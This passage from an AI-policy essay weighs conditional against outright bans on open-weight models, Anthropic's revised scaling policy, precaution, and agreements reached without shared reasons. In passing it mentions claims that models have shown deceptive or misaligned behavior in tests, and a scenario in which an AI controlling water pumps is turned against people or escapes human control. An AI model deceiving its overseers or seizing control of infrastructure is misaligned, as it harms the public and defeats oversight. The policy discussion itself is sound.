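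Karnofsky, who led the revision of the policy, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent harm but late enough to persuade the world to act. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky, who is not neutral, doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgments.

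In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. Williams and Freund assessed the change for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They began with a rather negative view of it and ended with a more favorable one. They think it is better for a company to admit that it won't pause than to leave in place a promise it won't follow, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

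Some critics were angrier. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes: "That's not how commitments work." Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such policies to matter mainly because they would lead to regulation, and that he had discussed escape clauses from the start. He had written in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone probably wouldn't keep risks low. But readers could easily have mistaken the original policy for a firmer promise.

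A law would solve two of these problems, because it would also bind a company's domestic competitors and the company couldn't rewrite it. But the test results would still be ambiguous, and the law wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

### When the trigger fails

To include these difficulties in the model, suppose the people judging the test are under so much pressure that the trigger fires in only 30 percent of dangerous cases, rather than 80. The conditional ban is then worth adopting only when *q* is above 10 percent, and the outright ban beats it once *q* passes 30 percent. The obvious remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't lose money when the trigger fires. The law should also specify what happens if the result is unclear, because by Anthropic's account it often will be.

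A late trigger reduces the value of a conditional ban even more. If developers publish some dangerous weights before the trigger fires, so that the ban achieves only half of its benefit, the ban is worth adopting only when *q* is above about 11 percent. If it achieves only a quarter, it isn't worth adopting at any value of *q*. This is a serious objection to conditional rules for open-weight models in particular, since nobody can undo their release.

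*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that late triggers may be normal. It considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly done it, and that companies should now pause as if they had promised to. One could fairly object that the trigger was badly chosen, since a model can deceive someone in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe. But anyone who wants to ignore a trigger written today could make the same objection.

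Karnofsky proposes a safety buffer, which makes the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a capability is near. An earlier trigger catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. If it fires in 95 percent of dangerous cases and 40 percent of the others, it is better than the original trigger when *q* is above 40 percent and worse when *q* is below that. So two people who agree on a conditional rule can still disagree about where to put the trigger, for the same reason they disagreed about the ban. Their disagreement is smaller, though. If *q* is 20 percent, the earlier trigger raises the expected loss by 0.75 compared with the original conditional rule, whereas an outright ban raises it by 3.

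### Guessed numbers and two worries at once

The results depend heavily on *D*, whose value is a guess, and a large enough value could justify almost any restriction. An irreversible catastrophe might deserve a value of 200 rather than 20. The outright ban would then be worth adopting if *q* were above 2.5 percent. It would beat the conditional ban from about 10 percent, because the one danger in five that the trigger misses would matter more than the cost of an unnecessary ban.

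In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of making policy, arguing that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has neither a useful record of similar events nor a precise model, so forecasters' estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

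They add that nobody can reliably tell whether some policies would help or do harm. They think restricting access to models might make a catastrophe *more* likely, for instance by leaving society dependent on a barrier that could fail. In that case *D* would be negative for the ban, and no value of *q* could justify it. Liberty is also hard to include in a cost-benefit calculation, because it isn't clear what number to put on a government interfering with what people may build or publish.

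This is a good reason not to let a formula decide whether to ban open-weight models, but a weaker objection to using one to find out which guesses matter. Incident reporting remains justified under almost any reasonable change to the estimates, while changing a single estimate can determine whether the ban is justified. Legislators who don't do the calculation still have to guess, but they may not notice what they have assumed.

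The model also makes a false assumption, which is that only one of the two worries can be right. It treats the future as either dangerous or not, and it assumes that universal sign-off would be nearly useless in a dangerous one. But hospitals would still have patients in a world with dangerous AI, and chatbots would still give some of them bad advice. If sign-off prevented the same everyday harm in that world, its *D* would be about 6 instead of 1, and it would be worth adopting at every value of *q*. The 50 percent limit in the table comes entirely from treating the worries as rivals. (Sign-off may still be a bad policy, because reviewers can make an accurate system worse.)

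### Precaution and the price of restriction

Some people think a government should act on a grave enough danger without waiting for good estimates of it. International environmental law calls this the precautionary principle. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

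Druzin, Boute and Ramsden apply this principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). They accept that experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but say that most who raise the danger claim only that nobody can rule it out. Waiting for proof could be fatal, because people could not correct their mistake after losing control of a hostile superintelligent system. They conclude that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already give states a legal duty to regulate this risk.

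The legal conclusion is doubtful. The paper itself cites a World Trade Organization panel, which noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of international law. The moral argument doesn't depend on this, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the principle "threatens to be paralyzing" because it can forbid both regulation and inaction. A ban on open-weight models might deprive defenders of a tool that would have stopped an attack, so a cautious government would have to fear the ban as well as the models. The Rio wording avoids some of this by limiting precaution to cost-effective measures, but a government then has to estimate the costs and effects, which the uncertainty makes difficult.

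Kapoor and Narayanan argue the opposite in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They point to encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it to hide their messages. The government imposed export controls, proposed giving the authorities access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In the 1990s, few officials could have estimated the value of those benefits, so any calculation they made would have understated the harm of the restrictions.

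Because Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that restrictions will escalate, they ask supporters of restriction to state where they would stop.

The encryption example is a warning against confident regulators, but it can also support precaution. The government was able to reverse its mistake, whereas it couldn't have withdrawn an engineered virus. This argument for precaution is strongest for the few harms that are irreversible. It doesn't justify a precautionary rule about hiring software, because an employer can usually find and correct the software's mistakes.

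In AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team rejects the idea that governments can set a risk aside because it is speculative or not immediate. In July 2026, some of the same people called for slowing the race to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want developing superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, and Daniel Kokotajlo argued that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

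A conditional rule can partly satisfy both sides. It allows a government to act before a disaster, in line with the precautionary principle. It also requires legislators to specify in advance what would justify a restriction and how far it would go. This addresses some of the fear of escalation, although legislators could still lower the trigger every year.

### Why not split the difference?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between the two worries will work. Transparency helps with both, so it requires no compromise. Where the worries conflict, a policy such as central control of AI may reduce one danger but increase the other.

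They are equally doubtful about mixing beliefs. They regard their own view and that of *AI 2027* as coherent accounts of how technology changes society, and warn that someone who picks parts from each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

These are strong objections to some compromises. If a government allowed American companies to publish only half of their most capable models, attackers would still have many to use, and researchers would lose the rest. The policy would do much of the harm of a ban while providing little of the protection.

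Under a conditional rule, the government follows one policy until the trigger fires and then switches to the other, instead of averaging the two. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that any error in their view will be a large one, a plan for switching is especially valuable. They want governments to be ready to change course, to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them fail, and to treat gathering evidence as a goal in itself. The model supports gathering evidence. If better tests made the trigger fire in 90 percent of dangerous cases and only 5 percent of others, the conditional ban would be worth one and a half times as much when *q* is 10 percent.

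### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reason

Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on modest reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstract question, they move to a more particular one. For example, two judges with incompatible theories of punishment can agree that a certain sentence is too long.

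Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought this idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They recommend it when a practical problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute won't end soon. For example, people worried about criminals misusing today's AI and people worried about far more advanced systems could both want researchers to think harder before publishing risky work. Politicians would also find joint proposals easier to use than a public quarrel. Incident reporting is another good candidate for such an agreement.

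People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. Such agreements help countries write constitutions, but they can hide large disagreements about particular cases (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). Stix and Maas fear the same outcome for AI. If everyone signs a statement that developers should be responsible, the agreement may change nothing and make it harder to see that the signatories want different laws.

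Capability skeptics and people who fear catastrophe can agree on a concrete rule and still disagree about it later, because they support it for different reasons. Suppose a state forbids AI to control its water supply. A skeptic might vote for the law because an AI could add the wrong amount of chlorine, while someone who fears catastrophe might vote for it because an AI that ran the pumps could use them against people or let an attacker do so.

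The law's two supporters may first disagree over whether it should cover a program that only recommends a dose, which a human operator almost always approves. The skeptic thinks it should, because automation bias means the program makes the decision in practice. The supporter concerned about catastrophic risk may be content to leave it out, since the program can't operate anything and the human can refuse.

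If the state could fund only one inspection a year, the skeptic would check the doses, and the other supporter would check whether the software could reach the pumps. A utility might pass either inspection and fail the other.

Finally, suppose that in years of trials a new system doses water more accurately than any operator. The skeptic's reason for the ban no longer applies, and keeping it would mean worse water. The supporter worried about catastrophic risk isn't reassured, because accurate dosing doesn't show that people could take back control. The *AI 2027* team's reservation in Asterisk's joint essay suggests that these roles might be reversed in practice.

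Legislators could prevent some of this by writing both reasons into the law, with a test for each. The ban might end only when the system made fewer errors than human operators did, and independent testers had shown that staff could shut it off and run the plant by hand. But negotiating these tests could destroy the agreement, since the supporters may have agreed only because nobody asked them how the ban would end.

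An expiry date favors ending a restriction. If a ban lapses after five years unless legislators renew it, a deadlock ends it, whereas a ban with no expiry date stays in force until they agree to repeal it. For a chatbot that takes notes for a therapist, letting the restriction expire by default seems reasonable, because the state can restore it if the chatbot does badly. For a system that controls a water supply, it would be safer to keep the restriction until the system has passed both tests.
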